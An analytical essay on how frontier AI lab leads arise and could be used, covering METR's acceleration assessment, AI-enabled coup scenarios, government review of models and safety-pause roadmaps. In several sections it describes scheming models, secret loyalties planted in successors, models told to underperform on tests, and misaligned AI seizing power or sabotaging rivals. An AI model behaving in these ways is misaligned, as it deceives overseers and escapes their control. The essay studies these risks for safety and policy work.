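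There is less public evidence about theft. ChinaTechNews mentions that US officials floated sanctions over alleged model theft, but that phrase can mean either distillation or a break-in, and an allegation doesn't show how many months anyone gained. Stealing a finished model, unlike anything else discussed here, would let a lab skip the time needed to train its own. A lab that only learned exactly how a rival's new model worked would still have to do that training, which takes three months in Epoch AI's example, and the leader would keep advancing in the meantime.

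### What pulls labs apart

Computing power is the most obvious source of a lasting lead. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on it as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and OpenAI spent even more. Epoch AI thinks that followers probably can't make up for a tenfold disadvantage by copying, and that US export controls on chips may widen the gap between the US and China over the next few years. Zhipu's chief executive, Tang Jie, has said it may already be widening. By November 2026 Anthropic had committed to spending $895.4 billion on computing power, according to its stock-market filing (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

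A lab needs more than chips to keep up with the leaders. Elon Musk's company xAI built two enormous data centres in record time but failed to produce a leading model, and it later handed one of the data centres to Anthropic. In mid-2026 Google had almost as much AI computing capacity as Microsoft and Amazon combined, yet Second Thoughts still described Google as failing to keep pace.

Revenue pays for chips. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and OpenAI $10 billion. Earlier that year, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* calculated that OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. Success also attracts investors and good researchers, who bring more success. Anthropic caught up even though this loop had favoured OpenAI for three years after the launch of ChatGPT.

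A lab whose AI speeds up its research might be harder to catch. In April 2026 Epoch AI described the speedup as perhaps noticeable but not "game-changing", and expected that to change within a few years. By October Anthropic had filed to go public. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reads the filing as a plan to have AI improve AI and a warning to investors that Anthropic would lose to its rivals if the plan failed. If Anthropic keeps its best model in-house, rivals can't use it to speed up their own research.

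### METR's measurement at Anthropic

The best evidence on how far this has gone is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the assessment, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, interviewed about fifteen employees, and studied internal data on test scores, training, staffing and the use of AI.

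They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the same data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

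When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR offers two possible explanations for the difference that don't involve Anthropic pulling ahead. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors had probably played a part when it began in late 2025. AI was not yet contributing highly significantly to the most important parts of model training without human help, but researchers at Anthropic had seen "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration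 over the next year.

Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said this information might accelerate other developers. It also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities before METR had reached any conclusion, so the assessment does not show how much of its lead Anthropic was giving up for safety. The secrecy may well slow diffusion, which a careful leader would want, but it also leaves the public relying on METR's judgement about how dangerous the situation is.

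### Time horizons

METR's other November measurement covers public models from many companies. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, at which the model succeeds half the time. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, researchers time people on a collection of tasks, run the model on the same tasks, and fit a curve to its successes and failures. The curve can be written as

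probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where t is the human time, h is the horizon and b is how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half. If b were 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person just under seven hours.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) finds that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase each year. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours on the new, harder tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

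The doubling time is more certain than the length of the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, which would put a 27-hour horizon anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't affect the doubling time, because the ratios between models stay the same. The doubling time might change if METR had timed stronger people on the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler could not test for that.

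The choice of tasks is a bigger problem. *How to game the METR plot* points out that an earlier collection had only 14 tasks in the range that mattered most, many of them in cybersecurity and machine learning, which labs were training for anyway. METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, with mixed results. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which takes the kind of judgement that someone running a research programme needs every day.

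*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts of this sort with data from inside the labs. At an 80% success rate, time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as those OpenAI found in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. This is good evidence that a time horizon is not the length of job a lab can hand over to an AI. It is weaker evidence against an acceleration, because researchers could work much faster by delegating many short tasks.

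### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the ordinary pace of progress. The company meets it if it observes or expects a doubling, AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of that doubling, and further acceleration seems likely. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) contrasts this with the private version of the same risk report, in which Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and acknowledged that the speedup might plausibly have exceeded two.

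METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a value of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low but said they might already have crossed the threshold, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. METR (2026) had made a similar complaint in May, when it agreed that the risk from Anthropic's automated research was very low but found that Anthropic's evidence did not establish this.

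On 9 November Anthropic said that it did not consider its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day it told prospective investors that the company had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the amended filing, in which Anthropic explains that it reached this conclusion from its expectations for later models and the general pace of its progress, not from what it had seen its existing models do. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the filing is about where the company's research is heading and not about a single model.

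Acting on expected acceleration has an advantage, because a benchmark can show that research has accelerated only after the research has produced a better model. Anthropic has admitted that it once did not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. The disadvantage is that outsiders can't examine an unpublished forecast. Anthropic did not say which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, and its forecasts were among the material it had redacted from METR's assessment. Anthropic, which would bear the consequences, also had to judge how much weight to give an estimate of 1.97 when the threshold was 2.

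### From a doubled pace to a takeoff

Doubling the overall pace of progress can require a larger speedup in the research itself. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) calculates that if better algorithms supplied half of the old pace and computing power is still growing as before, algorithms must improve three times as fast for the total to double. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, and thinks Anthropic has already crossed its threshold.

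The shortage of chips for experiments further raises the amount of labour needed. If progress in algorithms depends on the square root of labour and the square root of computing power for experiments, then tripling the rate of progress with the same chips takes nine times as much labour, and doubling it takes four times as much. The easy discoveries also run out sooner, so Cotra raises the estimate to roughly tenfold. Anthropic's staff have informally reported a gain of about twelvefold, but people are bad at estimating how much AI helps them, and METR criticised an earlier Anthropic survey partly for that reason.

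If those figures are right, algorithms at Anthropic are already improving at a rate near the bottom of the range that Davidson and Houlden expected once AI had replaced every human researcher. Cotra thinks the acceleration could compound, and a naive extrapolation would then lead to superintelligence within a year. But a takeoff requires the pace to keep rising, and one doubling doesn't show that it will. Because of the same diminishing returns that push up Cotra's estimate, Anthropic's AI must become steadily more helpful just to keep progress at twice its old rate. If an AI made researchers ten times as productive but never raised their productivity further, progress would speed up and then gradually slow down.

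METR's time horizons don't settle how fast progress is accelerating either. A constant doubling time of 3.6 months means very fast but steady growth on METR's scale, and nobody knows how a time horizon, measured in hours of human work, translates into the ability to speed up AI research. A takeoff of the kind Eth and Davidson describe should eventually make each doubling shorter than the last.

METR's assessment also covers only one company. If OpenAI's research has accelerated as much as Anthropic's, a lead that was short in the spring may now be even shorter in calendar time. If only Anthropic has accelerated, its position is much stronger than its public products suggest. Mowshowitz thinks a twofold speed-up is consistent with what both companies have been saying, which favours the first possibility, but companies' statements about themselves are weak evidence for comparing them.

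## Could a lead give one company power over everyone else, and who inside it would decide?

A lab several years of progress ahead of its rivals would gain power over them only if it used its AI to develop weapons, break into computer systems, win political influence or make a great deal of money. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar consider all these routes in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which examines how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to take over a state. They have in mind AI that outperforms the best human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking, far beyond anything that existed when their report came out.

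### How a capability gap could become power

With AI like that, a lab could put more intellectual labour into military research in a few months than the rest of the world does in ten years. It would still need materials, factories and tests to turn designs into weapons, and these take time and attract attention. Forethought suggests that robots could do the factory work too, leaving no human workers to report it. But such robots don't exist yet either, and people would notice a company building factories on that scale even if they didn't know what the factories were for. Someone who wants to take over a government may not have to defeat its whole army, though. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, and a few battalions have sometimes been enough when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

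Of these routes, cyber operations are the closest to anything that has already happened. *White House to host meeting on new AI review regime* (2026) reports that Anthropic at first refused to release its Mythos model to the public because it could expose weaknesses in the computer systems of banks, governments and hospitals. Anthropic instead gave the model to a handful of partners, so a private company decided who would benefit first. It didn't try to coerce anyone with this advantage, and OpenAI soon had a similar programme. A lab with worse intentions and a much longer lead would be more dangerous, particularly if armies depended on autonomous weapons. If one lab's AI had designed most of those weapons, they might share flaws, and someone with far better hacking tools might be able to disable or take over many of them at once.

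Gaining political influence doesn't require weapons or robots. A politician with sole access to a huge staff of expert AI advisers could use them to plan campaigns, choose allies and find gaps in constitutional safeguards. If most officials relied on the same AI for advice, whoever controlled it could also mislead them all at once. Forethought supports this with scenarios rather than measurements, and nobody knows how much influence better strategy can have on an electorate or a court. Opponents would also have AI, though perhaps not as good.

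Money is the most familiar source of power and probably the slowest of the four. A lab whose AI could do most paid work might earn enough to outbid its rivals for chips, buy some of those rivals, and make a government dependent on the taxes the lab pays.

All of this depends on one group having exclusive access to advanced AI, because many groups with equally good AI could keep one another in check. Forethought expects access to narrow because training costs are rising, because the first project to automate AI research may get far ahead of the others, and because governments may merge several projects into one for security. A leader could then extend its advantage by buying more chips, lobbying for restrictions on competitors or even sabotaging them. Training costs have risen as predicted, but in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI are too close to say which is ahead, and neither has anything like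 exclusive access.

### RAND's model of a widening lead

A profitable lead normally attracts imitators, who shrink it. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND report, models the conditions under which a lead would grow instead. The model tracks the gaps between two economies, a leader and a follower, in AI quality, AI adoption and hardware. The leader starts 3 to 24 months ahead. It has a decisive economic advantage if feedback between these gaps then widens its lead until no policy available to the follower could restore the balance.

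When chips are plentiful, this can happen without any self-improving AI if

β × ρ > a × b

Here β is how strongly wider use improves the AI, through data and experience, and ρ is how strongly improvements in the AI increase its use. The parameters a and b are the rates at which the quality gap and the usage gap would close by themselves as the follower copies and catches up.

Suppose a company leads its rivals in both experience and adoption, and the two gaps start out equal. Each gap would shrink by 20% a year on its own, but each also adds 30% of its size to the other every year, so both grow by about 10% a year. If each gap adds only 10% to the other, both shrink by about 10% a year. The same initial lead can therefore grow or disappear, depending on whether experience and adoption reinforce each other faster than rivals catch up.

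A chip shortage can protect the leader, even though it keeps the leader from expanding its use of AI as quickly as it would like. If the leader reinvests its extra income in hardware, it can run more AI, learn more from it and earn still more, while the follower can't afford to keep up. Sytsma calls this advantage a hardware moat.

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities. In about half of the runs, the leader became at least a hundred times as rich as the follower within 20 years. Self-improving AI was present in 96% of those runs. The gap reached a hundredfold without it in 82 runs, 80 of them through the hardware moat. The companion essay, also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives a median time to reach that gap of about 10 years with self-improving AI and 14.5 years without it.

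The 96% figure partly reflects how Sytsma set up the simulations. The model drew the strength of self-improvement at random from a range in which more than 60% of the values were positive, so roughly 2,500 of the runs had self-improving AI by assumption. More than three quarters of those runs reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5% of the other 1,500 or so. Economic feedback alone seldom produces extreme dominance in this model.

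The length of the head start had no clear effect on whether the leader pulled away. About a fifth of the runs ended with the follower catching up, whether the head start lasted three months or two years. A longer one mostly made the eventual gap larger. (That follows from the design of the model, in which the strength of the feedback determines the direction and the head start only provides something to amplify.)

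A gap in income would hold back a company less than a country, however, because a rival company can borrow from investors who expect it to catch up. Even a company a hundred times as rich as its competitors would still have to pay taxes and obey the law. Sytsma distinguishes an economic advantage from the ability to coerce anyone, and the model assumes that AI can replace human labour completely and works reliably. If the model's timing is right, governments would usually have years to notice what was happening.

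### A narrow edge in one field

A lab with a large enough lead in one dangerous field might not need economic dominance. *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* makes this case for an AI acting on its own behalf, but most of the reasoning also applies to people who control one. In a fast takeoff, the AI becomes so superior at everything that it doesn't matter which abilities it uses. Without a fast takeoff, it would need some offensive ability that exceeds the defences against it. The essay quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier, who thinks attackers usually benefit from new technology before defenders do, because laws and bureaucracy slow attackers down less. Defenders also have to stop every attack, since an attacker needs to succeed only once. Ordinary, gradual progress could therefore open a decisive gap between attack and defence.

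The argument depends on conditions that a company is less likely to meet than a hostile machine is. An attacker who relies on other people's power stations would harm itself by destroying the society that runs them, and would need some way to rebuild afterwards. The less selective the attack, the more it harms the attacker. An attacker who cares about the survivors must find a less destructive method, which probably takes more capable AI. A lab's executives live among the people they would be threatening, and their company needs customers, chips and electricity, so a purely destructive advantage would be of little use to them except as blackmail.

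A lab's leaders might still try something rash if they thought they were about to lose everything, and a government's threat to seize the lab could put them in that position. The essay makes a similar point about an AI that expects people to destroy it, which might attack before it was sure it could rebuild.

So even in a slow takeoff, a company only a few months ahead could have great power in a field where defence was very hard. The essay doesn't establish that such a field exists, or that a lab would reach it before its rivals or the defenders did. The same AI that finds software weaknesses can also help repair them.

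### Armies, coalitions and nuclear weapons

One objection is that a company has no army or territory. Its data centres depend on a host country for land and electricity, and the police can arrest its executives. Forethought replies that a company could gain control of a state's weapons instead of building its own, especially if it supplied the AI inside them. This would require the armed forces to deploy autonomous weapons widely and depend heavily on one supplier. Governments can avoid that dependence by buying from several independent companies, as Forethought recommends.

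Rivals could also form a coalition. Competing labs might pool their chips and research, suppliers might refuse to sell to the leader, and several governments might act together. Sytsma's simulations leave out alliances but give some idea of how well resistance might work. Once the leader is five times as rich as the follower, the follower begins slowing the leader's research and limiting its hardware growth. The strongest version of this policy prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of cases without self-improving AI, but in only 12% of cases with it. Resistance worked better when it began earlier.

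Rivals would have to know that they need a coalition, though. Other countries would notice an economy five times as rich as its neighbour, but rival labs might not notice a capability gap if the more capable models exist only on the leader's own servers. They would also have to trust one another enough to share their best work, which is difficult for companies that have spent years competing.

Nuclear deterrence is the best reason to doubt that a company could conquer the world. To remove the threat of retaliation, the company would have to find or disable nearly all of every nuclear power's hidden weapons, and a single failure could be catastrophic. An enormous lead in AI research might eventually make this possible, but nobody has shown how. A nuclear power that saw the attempt coming could also threaten to strike first.

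Deterrence offers much less protection against a coup in the country where the lab is based. A group that took over the American government from within would also control its nuclear weapons, and other countries would be unlikely to start a nuclear war to restore the constitution. Forethought worries that such a group could go on to dominate the rest of the world, though deterrence would still be an obstacle to that. The most important question is therefore whether the lab's own government could stop a coup, and the events of 2026 provide some evidence.

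### The Pentagon's action against Anthropic

In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which excluded it from military contracts. Anthropic had refused to remove restrictions that kept its AI out of autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The company argued that AI wasn't reliable enough for such weapons and that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic estimates that the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business.

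Courts have disagreed about whether this was legal. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down a parallel designation under a different law, ruling that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. The judge also blocked a government-wide ban on the company and an order that barred military contractors from doing any business with it. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the original designation by two votes to one, with the majority finding it reasonable and rejecting the claim of retaliation. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

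The case is good evidence that a state can impose heavy costs on a leading lab. But the Pentagon imposed them by refusing to buy from Anthropic and discouraging others from buying, which works only while a lab needs customers. A lab that could fund itself without customers would have less to fear from a blacklist, although the government could still cut off its electricity or arrest its leaders. The designation also didn't stop Anthropic from developing better models while the case was in court.

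It is also an odd example of a state restraining a powerful company, because Anthropic was trying to impose the limits. If the company had given in, the government would have gained more power over its citizens. Anthropic's values affected its own conduct, at considerable cost, but had less effect on what the Pentagon could do. OpenAI signed a contract to provide AI for classified systems the day after the government acted against Anthropic over Anthropic's contract.

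### The White House's review of new models

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that asks AI companies to voluntarily let federal agencies examine their strongest new models for up to 30 days before release. A classified test of a model's cyber capabilities determines whether the order covers it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). An earlier draft allowed 90 days. According to Lawfare, the White House cancelled a signing ceremony for that draft hours beforehand, reportedly after phone calls from technology leaders and a former White House adviser. Ordinary lobbying may therefore have shortened the review by two months, without any help from superhuman AI.

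Ten days after signing the order, the administration took much stronger action under a different law. The Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend all foreign access to its Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models after a report that users had got round their safeguards. Anthropic had to take both models offline entirely for more than two weeks. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticised the decision as arbitrary because it relied on export-control law rather than a formal test or an agreed threshold.

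Later in June, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it waited for approval before releasing the model more widely. In July, two people told CNBC that the administration was choosing which companies could have early access to new models, a choice the labs had previously made themselves. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that a White House official denied that the White House approved private companies' releases. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank that often criticizes the administration, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps amount to licensing in practice. Just Security had predicted in June that courts would quickly block a compulsory licensing scheme that had no basis in statute. The administration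 achieved much of the same effect by using an existing law against one company and making requests that another was reluctant to refuse.

A government can evidently interrupt a lab's business within days, but only if it knows there is a problem. The review covers models that a company intends to release, so a lab that kept its best model to itself and used it to build the next one might never ask for a review. This is uncertain because the administration had still not published the detailed rules by mid-October, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, notes that outsiders don't know which models they cover. Another gap is that the plan would exempt lower-cost "open" models, as Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in August in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*.

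Government review can also be too slow. The administration took about four months to set up a voluntary review, from the announcement of Mythos in April to the completion of the rules in August. If AI research ran at ten times its ordinary pace, a lab would make more than three years of ordinary progress in that time. The Commerce Department moved much faster, but without an agreed test, and a company with a strong legal department might have delayed a similar order in court.

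The objection that the state can step in is therefore a good one when a lab leads by a few months, but it is weaker when the lab's advantage is large, secret and growing quickly. Even a successful intervention might only transfer the power to a few officials. Forethought counts heads of state among the people most likely to attempt an AI-enabled coup, and warns that a single national project could have a lead of many years with no domestic rival to check it. The Center for American Progress gives an example that would not require a coup. Because the rules are secret, an administration could give its own party early access to a new model before an election and deny it to the opposition. There is no evidence that this has happened.

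### Who inside the lab would decide

The culture shared by everyone at a lab can differ considerably from the values of the few people who lead it. Most of the researchers might believe that the company should report a dangerous test result, while the chief executive would rather hide it. As long as the executive needs the researchers, their beliefs limit what the executive can do, because they can argue, refuse to do the work, leave for a competitor, or tell a regulator or a journalist.

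How well this works depends on how many people know. Suppose that each person who knows of an improper plan has an independent 5% chance of exposing it. If 200 people know, exposure is almost certain. If ten know, the chance is 40%, and if three know, it is 14%. Now suppose that a better culture raises each person's chance to 20%. This makes practically no difference when 200 people know, but the chance of exposure rises to 89% for a group of ten and 49% for a group of three. If only the executive and some AI systems know, the culture of the staff has no effect at all. (The real chances for small groups are probably lower, because leaders choose confidants for their loyalty and close colleagues influence one another.)

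In this simple case, culture matters most when a plan involves a moderately small group. As the lab's capability gap grows, several developments could make that group even smaller. The simplest is secrecy. In 2025, many employees at AI companies could use "helpful-only" models, which have few safety restrictions. As models become more dangerous, a responsible lab will let fewer people use them, to prevent theft and misuse. Fewer people will then know what the models can do and what the company is doing with them.

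Forethought doubts that these limits would apply to the people at the top. Executives have a great deal of power over their companies and could demand unrestricted, unmonitored access on the grounds that it made them more productive. Government officials could make a similar demand in the name of national security. Senior people can also direct more computing power to their own projects, and they might be able to conceal how capable a model was by instructing it to do badly on tests.

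Automation reduces employees' influence further, because a lab that replaces most of its researchers with AI no longer needs their agreement, and they can put little pressure on it by threatening to resign. The same automation could also speed up progress enough to put the lab years ahead of its rivals. The staff would then lose their influence at about the time the lab's decisions began to matter most to everyone else.

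One of Forethought's scenarios shows how this might happen without anyone planning a coup. A lab builds an AI to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. The engineers' culture leads some of them to argue that it should refuse unethical instructions too, but managers persuade the company that this would reduce productivity. The AI will therefore comply if the chief executive later asks it to give the next generation of models a secret loyalty, meaning a tendency to serve the executive's interests while appearing to serve the customer's. Those models could pass the loyalty on to their successors, and eventually to systems the lab builds for the armed forces.

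This scenario is speculative. In 2025 it would have been very difficult to put a secret loyalty into a leading model without anyone noticing, because people would have had to do a lot of technical work. Detection methods may also improve. But an auditor with weaker AI than the lab, or without access to the lab's training data, would be at a disadvantage.

### The AI's own values

An AI that replaces an employee need not be more obedient than the employee was. If a lab trains its models to refuse orders to break the law or deceive an auditor, they may do some of what a conscientious researcher would have done. They might even be more dependable in some respects, since they have no salary or career to protect. But copies of one model are likely to share the same blind spots, whereas human researchers have different consciences. An executive who found a way to persuade one copy could probably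 persuade them all.

A model may also end up with different values from the ones its developers intended. If a lab's AI does most of its work and secretly pursues aims of its own, neither the leaders nor the wider staff are really in charge. Forethought considers a scenario in which people use such an AI to stage a successful coup and the AI later takes power from them.

Governments may not want AI that refuses orders. Forethought argues that autonomous military systems should sometimes disobey a commander who insists that an order is legal, because soldiers' reluctance to follow illegal orders has been an important check on coups. The majority of the appeals court that ruled against Anthropic thought the Pentagon had reason to worry about the opposite risk, that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause important military operations to fail. Both risks are real, and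 it may be hard to design a model that refuses to take part in a coup but never fails in a legitimate emergency. A lab that tries will also have to persuade the government, its most powerful customer, to accept the model.

### What culture can settle beforehand

Someone who thinks lab culture matters can reply that it helps shape both the leaders and the AI. The people who run a lab when it is most powerful may have worked there for years. If the lab promotes people who admit mistakes and welcome bad news from tests, its leaders are more likely to do the same. Researchers with rare skills can also refuse to join a company whose leaders they distrust.

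This is a reasonable argument, but leaders also shape their staff. Founders choose their early employees and may stay in charge for decades, so a careful staff may be more the result of careful leadership than its cause. Leaders who want to recruit conscientious people also have a reason to appear conscientious themselves. And years of good behaviour under ordinary commercial pressure may not predict how someone will behave when offered control of a country.

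The wider staff have a more direct influence on the AI. They help write the rules for what a model should refuse, collect the data that trains it to follow them, and decide which failures are serious enough to fix. Forethought wants these rules to forbid any help with evading a lab's security or inserting secret loyalties. It also recommends that labs keep records of how their own people use AI, let outside auditors look for hidden loyalties, and design security that works even against senior executives. Labs should also share information about their models' capabilities with outsiders, so that knowledge of how far ahead a lab is can't be limited to a small group.

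A determined leader could undo much of this, for example by retraining the AI after the people who would have objected had gone. But some safeguards are harder to remove. An executive can't rewrite a contract with a government or abolish a regulator. It is also hard to justify removing safeguards that barely slow anyone down, and trying to remove them might alert people. Forethought also thinks that many of those who might seize power are opportunists, who would take an opportunity if one arose but would not spend years creating one. If so, even an imperfect safeguard could prevent most attempts.

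The timing of safeguards matters more than any particular one, because they all have to be in place before AI is capable enough to help with a coup. That may be before most people at the lab take the danger seriously. Employees have the most bargaining power while executives still need them to build the next model. If they want outside auditors to have a contractual right to inspect the lab's internal systems, they have a better chance of getting it before AI takes over their work.

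## How much safety can a leading lab buy by spending its lead?

A lab that spends its lead gains time for safety research, especially on alignment, which means making an AI pursue the aims its developers intend. How much this time improves safety depends on how fast research can go when AI does much of it, and on whether the lab's leaders are willing to use the time.

### Greenblatt's five plans

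In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt describes five situations, ordered from the most political will and time to the least. Plan A requires strong international cooperation and allows about ten years for safety work and a slow, controlled takeoff. In Plan B the US government secures one to three years, roughly the lead over China that Anthropic hopes export controls could bring. In Plan C a leading company spends its lead of two to nine months on safety, then quickly hands off to AI systems that may be only roughly ready. In Plan D the company's leaders give very little support, and a small internal team does what it can with limited computing power. In Plan E almost nobody is trying to reduce the risk, so the priority is to persuade people to try.

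Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% in Plan A and 75% in Plan E. These are one researcher's judgements, and someone who thought alignment much easier or much harder would choose very different numbers. The two estimates also don't show how much of the reduction from 75% to 7% a single company could achieve with a lead of a few months.

The scale accounts for both the length of a company's lead and its leaders' willingness to use it. A company that is nine months ahead but whose leaders refuse to slow down is effectively in Plan D, so the difference between Plan C and Plan D is mostly what the leaders care about. Greenblatt thinks efforts should focus on these two plans, in which the staff and leaders of AI companies have a critical role.

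### A roadmap for a responsible leader

In 2026 Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen worked out Plan C in more detail, in an alignment roadmap that accompanies AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*. *AI 2040* strongly favors the United States and China delaying superintelligence until 2040, but the roadmap is for a world in which governments haven't done so. It assumes that a responsible company is in front and that some American or foreign rival would overtake it within 1 to 12 months. It also assumes that the company's leaders will make large sacrifices for safety, such as slowing down for several months. But they lean towards going ahead, and will take a large risk of AI takeover to improve their chances of winning.

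The roadmap has four phases. The first, preparation, lasts until AI has more than tripled the productivity of labour in AI research, or can do nearly all of a fairly senior research engineer's job. If Cotra's estimate of a roughly tenfold gain at Anthropic is right, Anthropic has already completed this phase. In the second phase, the company keeps developing more capable models, gets as much safety work out of them as it can, and prepares for models that might be scheming, which means pretending to share their developers' aims while pursuing their own.

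The pause comes next and uses up most of the lead. It ends with the handoff. In the final phase, AI systems do nearly all the work of building their successors, handling outside threats and making strategic decisions.

The pause should normally begin when the company's AI is capable enough that it could take over both AI research and safety research if people trusted it. Nobody knows exactly where this point is. Larsen gives an 80% chance that AI would by then be speeding up AI research by a factor of between 5 and 100.

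Greenblatt and Larsen don't claim the plan is safe, and they write that takeover by misaligned AI is "arguably the most likely outcome". They recommend going ahead despite substantial risk because they think less careful developers would create even more risk. They also call the roadmap a very rough draft.

They also expect real companies to act much less reasonably, probably developing more capable AI too quickly but delaying the handoff for too long out of a misplaced desire to keep people involved. Control would then pass to AI gradually, without anyone deciding that it should, as people became too slow to follow what was happening.

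### Why the pause comes late

In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Greenblatt argues that a company that can pause for only a few months should mostly save that time until its AI is much more capable, because more capable AI can do more safety research per month. A month's pause is worth two months of ordinary work if AI doubles the speed of that research, and five months if AI makes it five times as fast. Greenblatt also expects governments and companies to grant extra time more readily once AI is more powerful, though he isn't sure of this.

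In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) gives another reason, which he calls a "safety windfall". Until the dangerous system exists, researchers have to study weaker ones and guess which lessons will carry over. Once they have it, they can examine and adjust the real system, partly with its help. Bostrom therefore expects very rapid safety progress for some weeks or months, fairly fast progress for about another year, and then diminishing returns. If the windfall is large, the best pause in his model often lasts a few months or a few years.

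That result does not show how long a lab with a close rival should wait, because Bostrom's model contains no competitor about to take the lead. It weighs delay mainly against the deaths of people now alive whom superintelligent medicine might save. The model also assumes the windfall. But if safety progress slows in this way, the first month of a pause improves safety more than the sixth, which favours a lab that can pause for only a few months.

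Bostrom also finds that a lab does better if it lets test results determine when the pause ends than if it fixes the length beforehand. In his model, the probability that a system fails a test equals the probability that it would cause a catastrophe. A system with a 10% chance of causing one passes 90% of the time, and a system with a 20% chance passes 80% of the time. Such tests can expose a very dangerous system but can't reliably tell those two apart. They also help only if the lab's leaders are still willing to change the launch date, which depends a lot on the lab's culture.

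Waiting to pause is risky because the lab must use increasingly powerful AI in the meantime. Greenblatt and Larsen accept some extra risk at that stage to have more time later. A lab might also notice the threshold too late. If AI research were running at ten times its ordinary pace, a lab that noticed three weeks late would have made about seven months of ordinary progress beyond the point where it meant to stop.

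With a bigger lead, the lab could also slow down earlier. Given ten years, Greenblatt would use some of the time to slow progress throughout, some for a long stop just before the handoff, and some after it. An early slowdown could also make sense if the main foreign rival advanced mostly by stealing the leader's models and methods. The leader would lose very little of its lead, because the rival would have less to steal and would slow down too.

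### Keeping some of the lead

The company still needs some of its lead after the handoff. Its AI systems will have to make sure each new generation is trustworthy, which takes extra work that a reckless rival can skip. If a new generation takes a month of capability research and another month of safety work, the rival gains a month every generation. Greenblatt thinks this extra work might be negligible, or ten times as large as the capability work.

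Greenblatt guesses that, after a good start, AI would have perhaps a better than 90% chance of managing the remaining risks with a small or moderate lead, such as one month. The good start is the difficult part, because it requires AI that isn't scheming and has sound judgement about questions whose answers people can't easily check. He doesn't expect anyone to know at the time how much lead to leave.

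The AI itself might be able to gain more time. If its alignment methods were easy enough to adopt, it could give them to rivals, who might then use them. It could also help to arrange regulation that slowed everyone down, or sabotage competing projects. The roadmap also lists the company taking over the world as a way to stop rivals. That would prevent a misaligned AI from taking over, but most people would not call it safety.

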